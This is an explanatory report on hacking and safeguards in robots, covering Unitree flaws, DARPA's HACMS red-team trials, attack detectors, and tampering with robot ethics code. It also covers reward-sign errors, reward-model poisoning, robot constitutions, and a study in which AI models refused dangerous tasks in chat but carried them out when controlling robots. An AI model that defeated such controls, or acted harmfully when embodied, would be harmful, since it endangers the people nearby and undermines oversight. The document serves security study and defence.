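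Five months later, another weakness emerged in how Unitree protects its firmware updates. An outsider could obtain the keys needed to alter an update, and the robot would still accept it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. There was no publicly known way to install an altered update without the robot's owner noticing, so an attacker would still have needed a separate way to deliver it. Proper code signing would have prevented the forgery, because robots that use it hold no key that can approve an update.

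In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid. Both give root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. To use the first, an attacker must be on the same network as the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.7. The other, CVE-2026-76640, can be used from Bluetooth range without a password and has a score of 7.7 in VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*.

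The Bluetooth attack relied partly on a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which would release a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account without checking whether that person owned the robot. Combined with faults in the robot's own software, this gave an attacker full control. Laflamme said an attacker could spy through the cameras and microphones, tamper with the robot's movement or turn off its collision detection (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). The G1 weighs about 90 pounds, so a collision could injure someone.

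Unitree responded much better this time. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and he praised its cooperation. The check stopped his demonstration from working, but according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the attack still worked for someone who already had the robot's key or an account linked to it. Fixing the faults in the robot itself required new firmware, which Unitree released as version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but Modern Robotics & A.I. noted that Laflamme has not checked this himself.

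Laflamme also showed, using two robots in a single room, that a compromised G1 could pass the attack on to another. He did not test how far it would spread in a warehouse or a military unit, where walls, distance and different software versions might stop it. The G1 EDU is mainly a machine for laboratories and universities, and Laflamme's work did not involve a weapon.

### How one secret or flaw exposes a fleet

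Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reported that all G1 units and several other Unitree models shared one built-in encryption key. An enemy who gets such a key from one robot, or from the control app, has it for all of them. Manufacturers find a shared key convenient because they can prepare every unit in the same way and any control app will work with any robot.

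Suppose an army has 200 robots, and in a given month the enemy has a 1% chance of extracting the key from any one of them, independently of the others. If every robot has its own key, the enemy will on average learn two keys and can misuse two robots. If all 200 share a key, the enemy has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of obtaining the key to the whole fleet. It would still have to get within reach of each robot to use the key, unless the robots could infect one another.

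The credentials stored in the Vision 60's app may create the same danger. INCIBE does not say whether every robot uses the same credentials, but companies normally give all their customers the same app. If the robots also share credentials, anyone with a copy of the app could learn how to log in to robots they had never seen. An owner could prevent this by changing the credentials on each robot, if the software allows it.

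Separate keys do not protect against a software flaw, because every robot running the same software has the same flaw. An attacker who learns to exploit it on one robot can repeat the attack on the rest, and can practise on a machine bought or captured elsewhere. The owner has to update all 200 robots, including any that are on a mission or out of contact. An army could buy several different models so that one flaw didn't affect them all, but it would need more spare parts, more training and more people who understand the software.

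Laflamme's attack on the G1 involved a shared cloud service as well as shared software. The robots had their own keys, but Unitree's service could unlock them all, so one missing check exposed every G1 EDU running the vulnerable firmware. The shared service also made part of the repair easy, because Unitree stopped the published attack with one change to the service and nobody had to update a robot. But a manufacturer that holds every robot's key can also give those keys to someone else or refuse them to the owner.

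Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised users of Unitree robots to keep them on isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn off Bluetooth. The restrictions that failed to keep attackers out could still hinder owners who try to fix the flaw themselves. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum.

### Figures from a new database of robot flaws

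The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026 that collects known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. The security company VicOne helped to build it. In VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions*, the company describes the group as independent of any vendor, though VicOne itself has a commercial interest in robot security. The group's first analysis used data up to 16 November, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reported these results:

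| Records examined | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,134 assessed records of all kinds | An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| 1,134 assessed records of all kinds | An attacker must touch the hardware | 8 | 0.7% |
| 255 robot records | An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
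| 255 robot records | There is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| 255 robot records | The flaw could have serious effects on physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

The Vision 60 fits this pattern, since five of its six flaws need no physical contact with the robot and none has a confirmed fix. About half of the robot records have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of those for AI software. Some of the robot flaws without a confirmed fix may have fixes that nobody has made public. The safety figure is the group's own judgement of what could happen, not a count of injuries or attacks.

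These percentages describe the flaws that people have found and published, so an army cannot use them to estimate how likely its own robots are to have one. Mayoral-Vilches says researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Few outsiders can buy an armed robot and take it apart, and an army that finds a flaw in one has good reason to keep it secret. AI tools that search for flaws will probably lengthen the public list, but they will not make military robots easier for independent researchers to obtain.

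## Tests in which researchers attacked military vehicles on purpose

Much of the public evidence about attacks on military robots comes from tests that armed forces paid for. One of the best documented is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2012 to 2017. DARPA wanted to know whether software backed by mathematical proof could keep attackers out of drones, helicopters and ground vehicles. It hired a red team to attack the vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the vehicles' software.

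Fisher, Launchbury and Richards explain in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the red team had the design documents and all the source code, but at first an attack counted only if it worked without physical contact. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an enemy can use one against many vehicles at once.

The red team connected to an unmodified commercial quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. They also compromised an unmodified version of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, within an hour. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to configuration and memory faults involving other companies' components. The attackers could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose,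 according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein and colleagues, 2018). Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

### Separating flight from everything else

The Little Bird has two main computers. The flight computer keeps it in the air, and the mission computer communicates with the ground station, runs the camera and sends commands to the flight computer. In the original helicopter, the mission computer ran one large program on the Linux operating system, so little prevented a fault in one part from affecting the rest.

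The designers divided the mission computer into compartments. They left the camera software on Linux and sealed it in one compartment because they expected it to have flaws. Another compartment held the secret keys and checked every command from the ground. Commands could reach the flight computer only through this second compartment. An attacker who took over the camera software could therefore send false data to the mission software, but could not read the keys or command the flight computer.

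Boeing's engineers did most of this work themselves, in stages. They first moved the whole old system into a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. This step added no security but let them split the system into several virtual machines with limited connections between them. They then rewrote the most important parts as small programs that did not need Linux, using a programming language that rules out many common memory errors.

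### What a proof about software covers

The compartments depend on the kernel, the central part of an operating system, which controls what memory and hardware each program may use. HACMS used a kernel called seL4, developed in Australia. Under seL4, a program can use a resource only if it holds a digital permit that specifies the resource and what the program may do with it. The camera software had no permit for the keys or the connection to the flight computer.

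Ordinary testing cannot show that a kernel will always enforce such rules, because it tries only some of the possible cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take roughly 585 years. Formal verification covers every case by reasoning about the program instead of running it. Researchers write a specification, which states exactly, in logic, what the program may do. They then prove that the code can do only what the specification allows, and a separate program checks each step of the proof.

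The researchers proved that the seL4 kernel's code matches its specification. They also proved that, in a correctly configured system, no program can gain more access than the designers gave it, change data it has no right to change or read another program's data without permission.

The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct, not counting nine more spent improving the tools. Because proofs take so much work, the HACMS designers did not try to prove everything. They let the Little Bird's flight computer keep a commercial operating system without such a proof because only the mission computer could reach the flight computer.

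### The red team's trials

| Trial | Vehicle | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuild | Quadcopter | Documents, source code and six weeks | Took control in flight |
| Before the rebuild | Little Bird | The same | Compromised it within an hour |
| End of phase 1 | Rebuilt quadcopter | The same, with wireless attacks only | Did not get in |
| End of phase 2 | Rebuilt quadcopter and Little Bird | The same, plus root access to the camera's compartment | Destroyed the quadcopter's camera software but could not get out of the compartment |
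| Flight in February 2017 | Little Bird | Malware on a USB stick and in the camera software | Compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight |

The phase 2 trial is the strongest evidence that the separation worked, because DARPA let the attackers start inside the vehicle with full control of one compartment. The red team attacked from that compartment while the quadcopter was flying. The camera software failed completely, but the quadcopter kept flying.

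The February 2017 flight took place near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard the Little Bird. The testers tried to spread a virus through the mission computer from a maintenance USB stick. They also used altered camera software, simulating a part tampered with before delivery, to try to change the route and send the helicopter into airspace they had marked as forbidden. The Little Bird flew its planned course, and the pilot did not touch the controls.

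DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since. In 2021 it challenged hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal the quadcopter, and they failed, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*.

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, credits the builders with an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but also records vulnerabilities that remained at the end. The red team found ways to make an aircraft break its geofence, the software boundary it was supposed to stay inside, and to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the designers had misjudged how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Weaknesses in communications remained because DARPA had excluded much of that subject from the programme. Some users also misunderstood what the tools had proved and could have ended up with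 an insecure system that they believed was safe.

These findings are consistent with the builders' account. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team as finding no memory corruption and no break in the separation between compartments in the final verified components. The remaining flaws were in what the designers had asked the software to do, in how people used the tools, or in areas the programme did not cover.

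The braking problem shows how a correct proof can still allow a crash. Suppose designers assume that a robot can slow by 4 metres per second every second. They prove that, when travelling at 6 metres per second, it always starts braking at least 5 metres from an obstacle. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the robot needs 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 metres and stops in time. On mud it might slow by only 2 metres per second every second and need 9 metres to stop. If it started braking 5 metres away, as the proof allows, it would hit the obstacle.

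### What the proofs leave out

A forged satellite position could lead a drone out of its permitted zone even if its geofence software has been proved correct, because the proof doesn't guarantee that the sensor data is true.

The proof also does not cover stolen keys. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user could do with a military drone. They concede that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over that user's identity. They also could not guarantee that commands would arrive, because anyone can jam a radio, but they could require the drone to reject unauthorised commands and follow a set routine when it lost contact.

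The proofs also have gaps closer to the hardware, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. They assume that the hardware works, that nobody has tampered with it, and that no other device on the computer overwrites the kernel's memory. They also leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. An enemy who captures a robot can open it up and tamper with the hardware, so that assumption may not hold. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* warns developers that using a verified kernel does not make the rest of the system verified.

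A proof also applies only to the program that the researchers examined. It does not stop the holder of the signing key from installing a different one. The key holder could also use the compartments to restrict the other parties. For example, a manufacturer could let an army change the camera software but not the flight software, and an army with its own key could stop a contractor's program from accessing the weapon.

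### Military use in 2025 and 2026

The US armed forces are still testing these methods. In June 2025 the Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, as the first weapon in a series of pilot projects, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). Each project lasts about two years and measures how much the tools improve security and how much money, time and expertise they require. Full results for the Reaper are therefore unlikely before mid-2027.

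The Army has tried formal methods on the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle made by Polaris. In *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) say that even a red team that had hacked the MRZR could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. All three work with DARPA and want the Army to use DARPA's tools more widely, but they describe the successes so far as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". They also cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of the tools could remove 80 to 90% of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities. DARPA paid for the tools, and the pilot projects have not yet tested its estimate.

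Collins Aerospace (2025) reported completing a first integration of seL4 with RapidEdge, its mission software for drones. This project and the earlier ones are all trials or development work, and none involves a fleet in regular service.

The labor required is one reason for the slow progress. The seL4 team proved about 900 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, proving the 87,000 lines of the Little Bird's original mission software would take about 96 person-years. This estimate is rough because the effort varies greatly between programs, and HACMS showed that designers can leave much of the code unproved.

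AI could make proofs cheaper. The Collins team plans "push-button" verification and AI that repairs a proof after someone changes the code (Collins Aerospace, 2024). An army would not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because the checking program examines every step, as it does with a human proof. People would still have to make sure that the specification described the right behaviour, and a cheaper proof would not have corrected the braking model in HACMS. No public figure appears to exist yet for how much AI-written proofs save on a military vehicle.

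### Detecting an attack on a ground robot

Proofs are meant to keep an attacker out or confined to one compartment. Two groups have studied how a ground robot could detect an attack in progress.

Researchers in Australia, working with the US Army, staged a man-in-the-middle attack on a small robot. In this kind of attack, the attacker intercepts messages between two parts of a system and can alter them. False messages overwrote the real guidance data, and the robot stopped responding to its operator. Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* calls the robot the GVT-BOT, but the summary of the researchers' paper calls it the GVR-BOT, which is also the name of a robot used in HACMS, according to Heiser (2020).

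The researchers then turned recordings of normal and hostile network traffic into images and trained a neural network to tell them apart. In live tests the system was 99% successful at preventing the attack, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. But they had trained it to recognise this kind of attack, so the result does not show how well it would detect an unfamiliar one. They planned further tests on faster machines such as drones.

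Kaasen and other Norwegian researchers attacked the THeMIS, a tracked robot made by Milrem, on the assumption that an enemy had already taken over one of its internal components. They tried their attacks in a simulator first because some could damage the vehicle. On the real robot, they connected a computer to the internal network and flooded the network with traffic, which froze the video and cut the operator's connection. They also sent false messages that made the generator shut down and restart repeatedly, and stopped for fear of breaking it. Other messages applied the brakes. The researchers warn that an attacker could release the brakes in the same way and set the vehicle moving out of control.

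The THeMIS had no authentication switched on between its internal components. Its communication software supports it, but the researchers could not turn it on because Milrem controls the code. Owners of the Vision 60 may face the same obstacle. Kaasen and colleagues think authentication would have done little against most of their attacks, since a compromised component would already hold valid keys, but they could not test this.

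HACMS-style separation would help if the enemy controlled a camera that does not need to operate the brakes. It would help much less if the enemy controlled the component that normally sends driving commands, because that component needs permission to send them.

The Norwegian team also used the recorded traffic to train a simple detector. Networks carry data in small units called packets, and the detector missed fewer than 1% of the hostile packets and raised false alarms on about 5% of the harmless ones. Around 95% of the recorded packets were hostile, whereas on a normal mission almost none would be. If 100 packets in a million were hostile, a detector with these error rates would catch about 99 of them and raise roughly 50,000 false alarms. Kaasen and colleagues expect more realistic traffic to weaken their results considerably.

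The researchers also expect that choosing a response will be harder than detecting the attack. A robot could ignore a suspect sensor, discard certain messages, continue its mission or abandon it. If it reacted automatically to false alarms, an enemy might be able to stop it just by making its network traffic look suspicious.

### AI tools that search for flaws

AI is making it quicker to find weaknesses in robots. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to help find 38 flaws in a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. This took about seven hours of total working time.

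The paper's abstract exaggerates the difference by contrasting this with months of specialised research. The paper itself estimates that human experts would have needed 33 hours, less than five times as long. A human-led outside team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. Alias Robotics, which employs several of the paper's authors, developed the AI tool and sells robot security, so it benefits if people believe that AI has made robots much easier to hack.

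The authors also argue that anyone with such a tool can now do work that used to require an expert. The tool started with only the name of each product, but security researchers guided it throughout, so the study did not test what a beginner could achieve. None of the three robots was military.

Attackers and defenders can use the same tools, so much depends on who can act on a flaw first. Defenders probably gain more while a robot is still in development, because the manufacturer has the source code and can correct flaws before any enemy sees the machine. Once the robot is in service, the advantage probably moves to attackers, because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to write a correction, test it and install it on every robot. DARPA says that testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. At least one manufacturer, the exoskeleton's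 maker, told the researchers that it was not accepting reports of flaws.

AI may help an army find flaws in its robot's software, but this is least useful to an army that cannot change the software, because only the manufacturer can fix what is found. DARPA has developed tools for repairing programs whose source code is no longer available, and the Army's MRZR trial was part of that work. Such tools could let an owner fix a flaw itself, but only if the robot accepts updates that the manufacturer has not signed.

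## An experiment that made an ethical robot aggressive by changing one line of code

The designers of the HACMS drones let an authorised user give any order, even one that would destroy the aircraft. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted armed robots to refuse some orders. He proposed building the laws of war into a robot's software so that it would not fire when firing was illegal. But these limits are code, so someone can change them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) programmed a small laboratory robot to help a person win a game. They then changed one line of its code, and the robot made the person lose.

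### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin called his software an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. Before the weapon can fire, the ethical governor checks each attack that the robot's other software proposes.

The governor applies two kinds of rule. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and forbid attacks on places such as hospitals. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and specify which targets the robot must attack. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The software then compares weapons and aiming points to find the combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If every option would cause more harm than the target's importance justifies, the robot does not fire.

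In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) tested part of the design on a simulated mission based on a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. Before the mission, the software correctly warned the operator that the robot had an obligation to attack the fighters but could not fire near cultural property.

This was a proof of concept that assumed future robots would be able to tell fighters from civilians. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, Nallur (2020) doubts that any known governor could judge whether a response is proportionate.

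The design lets people overrule the governor in both directions. One operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, as with an emergency stop. To make it fire when the governor forbids it, two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each send a separate authorisation. The operator first sees every rule that the shot would break and has to tick each one off. The system also logs the override and sends a notice to military lawyers and international authorities. Even with these safeguards, Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overrides that allow the robot to fire. They suggest it may be wise to leave them out of the design, so the robot could err only by not firing.

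The software represents permission to fire as a single variable that is either true or false. An override reverses whatever value the governor has set. The two-person rule prevents an operator from changing this variable alone, but it does not stop someone who can rewrite the software, because the two-person check is also software.

Arkin and colleagues also kept most forms of machine learning out of the governor because they wanted written rules that a commander could inspect and correct before a mission. Being able to read the rules would also help an intruder find the one to change.

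### Two robots and two buttons

Vanderelst and Winfield based their experiment on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and a person bets on which cup it is under. They imagined a robot assistant that could see through the cups and help the person choose.

The researchers used two unarmed Nao robots, walking machines about 60 centimetres tall, in a laboratory arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong. One robot, the player, stood in for the human and set off towards a button without knowing which was correct. The other robot, the assistant, knew which button was correct.

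The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. About once a second, software that the researchers call an ethical layer predicted where both robots would end up after each of these five actions. It inferred the player's goal from the direction the player was moving, and assumed that the player would always go where the assistant pointed. The layer then scored the predicted results. If the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2, it made the assistant take the action with the best score.

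The formula for the score is:

q = 1/(1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the distance in metres between a robot's final position and the wrong button, and e is a constant of about 2.718. The researchers set t to 0.25, so a robot that ends up 0.25 metres from the wrong button scores 0.5. They set β to 10, which makes the score rise steeply around that distance.

The layer calculates one q for the player and another for the assistant. The ethical robot takes the action that gives the player the highest q, while the competitive robot maximises its own q and ignores the player's. The aggressive robot takes the action that gives the player the lowest q. The three programs differ only in the line of code that makes this choice.

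If the buttons are 2 metres apart, a player at the correct button has d = 2, so q = 1/(1 + e^(−17.5)), which is about 1.0. At the wrong button, d = 0 and q = 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. The table shows the scores when the player is walking towards the wrong button and the assistant is standing midway between the two. It assumes the assistant would reach the wrong button first if it walked there. The player would then stop half a metre short, because both robots have software to avoid collisions.

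| Assistant's action | Where the player ends up | Player's q (ethical) | Assistant's q (competitive) | Minus the player's q (aggressive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 1.000 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | Half a metre from the wrong button | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to the correct button | Correct button | 1.00 | 0.999 | −1.00 |
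| Point to the wrong button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |

The ethical robot points to the correct button, because that gives the player the highest score. The competitive robot walks to the correct button itself. For the aggressive robot, three actions tie with a score of −0.08, and all of them leave the player at the wrong button. In the experiment, the aggressive robot did nothing and let the player lose.

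If the player is already walking towards the correct button, the ethical robot has no reason to interfere. The competitive robot goes to the same button and blocks the player's path. For the aggressive robot, doing nothing scores −1.0 and pointing to the wrong button scores −0.08, so it points to the wrong button. The player then changes direction and loses.

The minus sign reverses the behaviour because it reverses the ranking of the actions, so the most harmful action now gets the highest score. The assistant's predictions are as accurate as before, but it now uses them against the player.

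The published figures show 18 runs, three for each combination of robot type and starting choice by the player. That is too few to estimate how reliably the robots behave, but the reversal follows from the arithmetic, and Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising".

The researchers were editing their own program, so the experiment shows how little an intruder would need to change, but not how hard it would be to get in. If a robot accepts only signed software, changing one line is as hard as replacing the whole program. The small size matters more when the people who approve the software miss the change. Nallur warns that a typing error could reverse the priorities of a robot that scores its actions this way.

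### A reversed score and a missing prohibition

Tampering would affect Arkin's governor differently, because its prohibitions can only block attacks. Deleting the rule that protects hospitals could let the robot fire at an enemy position beside one, but it would not make the robot seek out hospitals to attack. The laboratory robot's ethical layer ranks actions and makes the robot carry out the one ranked highest, so reversing the ranking gives it a harmful goal.

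Part of Arkin's design also ranks options, to find the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm. If an intruder reversed that ranking, the robot would favour the most destructive option. The separate prohibitions could still rule out some of the worst attacks, unless the intruder had changed them too. A designer could make it harder to change both by putting the prohibitions and the ranking in different compartments, as the HACMS team did with the helicopter's camera and keys.

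The laboratory game also makes it unusually easy to turn good behaviour into bad, because it has only two buttons and leading the player away from one means leading them to the other. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) points out that ethical and unethical behaviour are not necessarily symmetrical, and that combining ethical rules can produce behaviour nobody predicted. On a battlefield, "avoid harming civilians" has no single opposite, so a faulty governor might make a robot erratic rather than consistently aggressive.

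### Winfield's three risks

Alan Winfield describes three risks in the 2018 paper and in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). The first is that a dishonest manufacturer could hide unethical behaviour in its robots to exploit customers or gain an advantage over competitors. He compares this to Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests. He sees no technical defence, though fear of exposure and published ethical standards may discourage it.

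An army may have more ways to protect itself than a private customer. If it has the source code, it can look for hidden behaviour and try to prove that certain actions are impossible. But an owner without access to part of the code, as with the THeMIS, has to rely mostly on testing, which can miss hidden behaviour. Volkswagen's cars, for example, had software that could detect an emissions test and behave differently during it.

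A second risk is that a user or support engineer might, by mistake or on purpose, choose settings that take the robot outside acceptable limits.

Winfield considers hackers the most serious risk. He imagines someone turning a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons by altering their ethics settings. Any robot can be hacked, but he argues that an explicitly ethical robot is especially vulnerable because a few rules control so much of its behaviour.

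This argument is stronger for a car or a care robot than for a robot with a gun. An intruder who controls an armed robot's software could make it shoot civilians whether or not it has a governor. A governor helps the intruder mainly if it supplies something useful, such as predictions of how people will react or how many of them a weapon will hurt.

### Hard-coding, encryption and approval by a server

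Winfield proposes replacing adjustable settings with hard-coded rules, which are fixed in the software so that users and engineers cannot alter them. This would not stop someone who could replace the software. It would also be awkward for an army, because rules of engagement change from one mission to the next. One compromise would be to hard-code the laws of war and let commanders add only stricter rules.

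Hard-coded rules can still be open to inspection. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* recommends storing the rules in a standard, readable format, protected against hackers, so that regulators and accident investigators can examine them. Code signing could provide that protection while keeping the rules readable.

Winfield also suggests encryption, but it gives only partial protection. The robot needs the key to use its own rules, so someone who captures the robot may find the key. Encrypting the rules doesn't protect the code that applies them, either. The line changed in the experiment was part of the code that calculates the score, and a similar change could reverse the effect of rules that nobody had touched. A signature covering both the rules and the code would be more useful. Winfield accepts that determined hackers might still steal the keys.

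In *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, a blog post about the experiment, Winfield (2016) also suggested making the robot get approval from a secure server. The server would authenticate the robot's rules and send back a cryptographic "ticket" that switched on its ethical functions.

In the 2016 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield proposed disabling the whole robot if the check fails. In the version published in 2018, they proposed disabling only its ethics, so the robot would keep running without explicit ethical behaviour. Winfield proposes the same in his Robohub article.

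If a failed check disables an armed robot completely, an enemy could stop the robot by jamming its link to the server. If the check disables only the ethics, jamming could leave a working weapon without its governor. Disabling only the ethics makes more sense for a care robot, which would still have ordinary safety features such as collision avoidance. An armed robot could instead lose only its permission to fire, so that it could still drive home. This would fit Arkin's idea of a robot that errs only by not firing, but an enemy could still use jamming to stop it from firing.

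The server would also give whoever ran it power over every robot that depended on it. A manufacturer running the server could withhold approval and disable an army's robots during a war, and if the army ran it, its commanders could approve different rules. The server might approve the correct rules while the robot was running others.

In 2016 Winfield believed that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that the answer was to make their ethics impossible to hack. As he thought about these problems, he changed his mind, and by 2018 he had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, even with strong regulation.

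### Replies to the experiment

Readers of Winfield's blog objected that he had tested only one simple design. One suggested adding separate processors, wired directly into the motor controls, that would stop any movement likely to hurt a person. Another proposed spreading ethical checks throughout the robot's software. Either design would force an intruder to make several changes instead of one. But someone who held the signing keys for all the parts could still change them together, and scattered checks would be harder for an army to inspect.

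A reader also proposed combining the ethical score with a score for how effective an action would be, so that reversing the combined score would make the robot choose actions that were both unethical and ineffective. This works only if the fault reverses both parts. In a later accident at OpenAI, a fault left an AI system both harmful and competent.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects several researchers' views on machines that make moral decisions. Adam Poulsen argues that possible misuse is not a good reason to stop the research, partly because these machines have not left the laboratory. Erica Neely thinks it unreasonable to demand that any machine be impossible to misuse, since a person can hurt someone by dropping a heavy object out of a window. Winfield, who also contributed, considers the research worthwhile but remains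 sceptical about using such machines in the real world. If they are used, he wants them tested and verified to tougher standards than other robots.

These replies defend laboratory research better than they defend putting ethical robots into service. Poulsen's point about laboratories would no longer apply once an army had deployed such a robot. Neely's comparison with a heavy falling object also leaves out scale, because one altered program can affect every robot that installs it.

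In the same paper, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson want machines to follow an explicit ethical principle so that people can examine the reasons for the machines' actions. Arkin wanted readable rules for much the same reason. Neither the experiment nor the replies show how to keep rules easy to inspect without making them easier for an intruder to find.

### Limits in trained neural networks

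Many newer robots use neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training. No single line of the finished program contains a rule such as "do not harm people", so an intruder cannot reverse that rule by adding one minus sign. But the program that trains the network may contain such a line.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a similar reversal caused by a programming error at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model by rewarding it for text that people preferred, and the error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally be expected to produce nonsense, but the error also reversed the penalty for straying from natural language, so the model learned to write fluent text of the kind people liked least. An error like this in a robot's training could affect every copy of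 the finished network, and if the manufacturer didn't notice it, every copy would carry a valid signature.

A small amount of harmful data can have a similar effect. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), further training on 1,000 harmful examples from one subject area reversed a reward model's preferences in seven other areas. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model that the researchers had built the reward model from. This suggests that a network that produces a score, like q in the button game, may be easier to reverse than one that produces behaviour directly. A corrupted reward model could teach harmful behaviour to a model that controls a robot, though it would not control the robot itself.

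Some designers are putting readable rules back into robots that run on neural networks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tests "constitutions", lists of safety rules in ordinary English that a model receives before its other instructions. The best result matched the desired judgements in 84.3% of cases. The paper presents it as an advantage that people can read and modify the rules. But because the rules are again in one short text, someone with access to it could rewrite them without knowing how to program.

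The constitution and the model's training can each provide some protection if the other fails. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, detailed constitution held up better when the underlying model was hostile or compromised, whereas a short, general one relied more on the model behaving well. If an intruder replaced the constitution, the model's training would be the main remaining protection.

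That protection may be weak in a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading AI models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18 to 25% when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot. Six of the models also directed the grippers of a real robot, and they refused in 18% of 612 trials.

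Many of these failures happened because the models did not recognise an object or foresee the danger, not because of their values. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every time it was asked in text to stab a baby doll, then attempted it in every simulated trial, despite having the same list of objects. The study used only five tasks, each with one wording, and none involved a military robot. Still, nobody had tampered with the models, so the results suggest that restrictions trained into a chatbot may fail in a robot even without an attack.

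If a robot keeps learning after delivery, people can also change its behaviour without touching its code. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline 16 hours after launch in 2016 because users had taught it to make objectionable statements. Code signing would not prevent this, because the robot's own approved software makes the changes. Arkin and colleagues avoided the problem by not letting the governor's rules change during a mission.

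An owner cannot remove a trained restriction, such as those in Anthropic's Claude models, by deleting a rule. The owner may be able to get around the restriction with different instructions, or weaken it by retraining the model. Retraining requires access to the weights or a supplier willing to do the work. The owner would then have to test the new model to find out what else had changed, because reading the weights would not show this.

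## DJI drones and soldiers who remove the manufacturer's limits

DJI, a company in Shenzhen, China, makes most of the world's consumer drones. It says it makes them only for civilians, but both armies in Russia's war on Ukraine use them to find targets and drop explosives. Several limits that DJI built into its drones hinder soldiers. These limits are ordinary code, unlike the restrictions trained into a neural network, so anyone who can get altered firmware to run on the drone can remove them.

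### Where DJI put its limits

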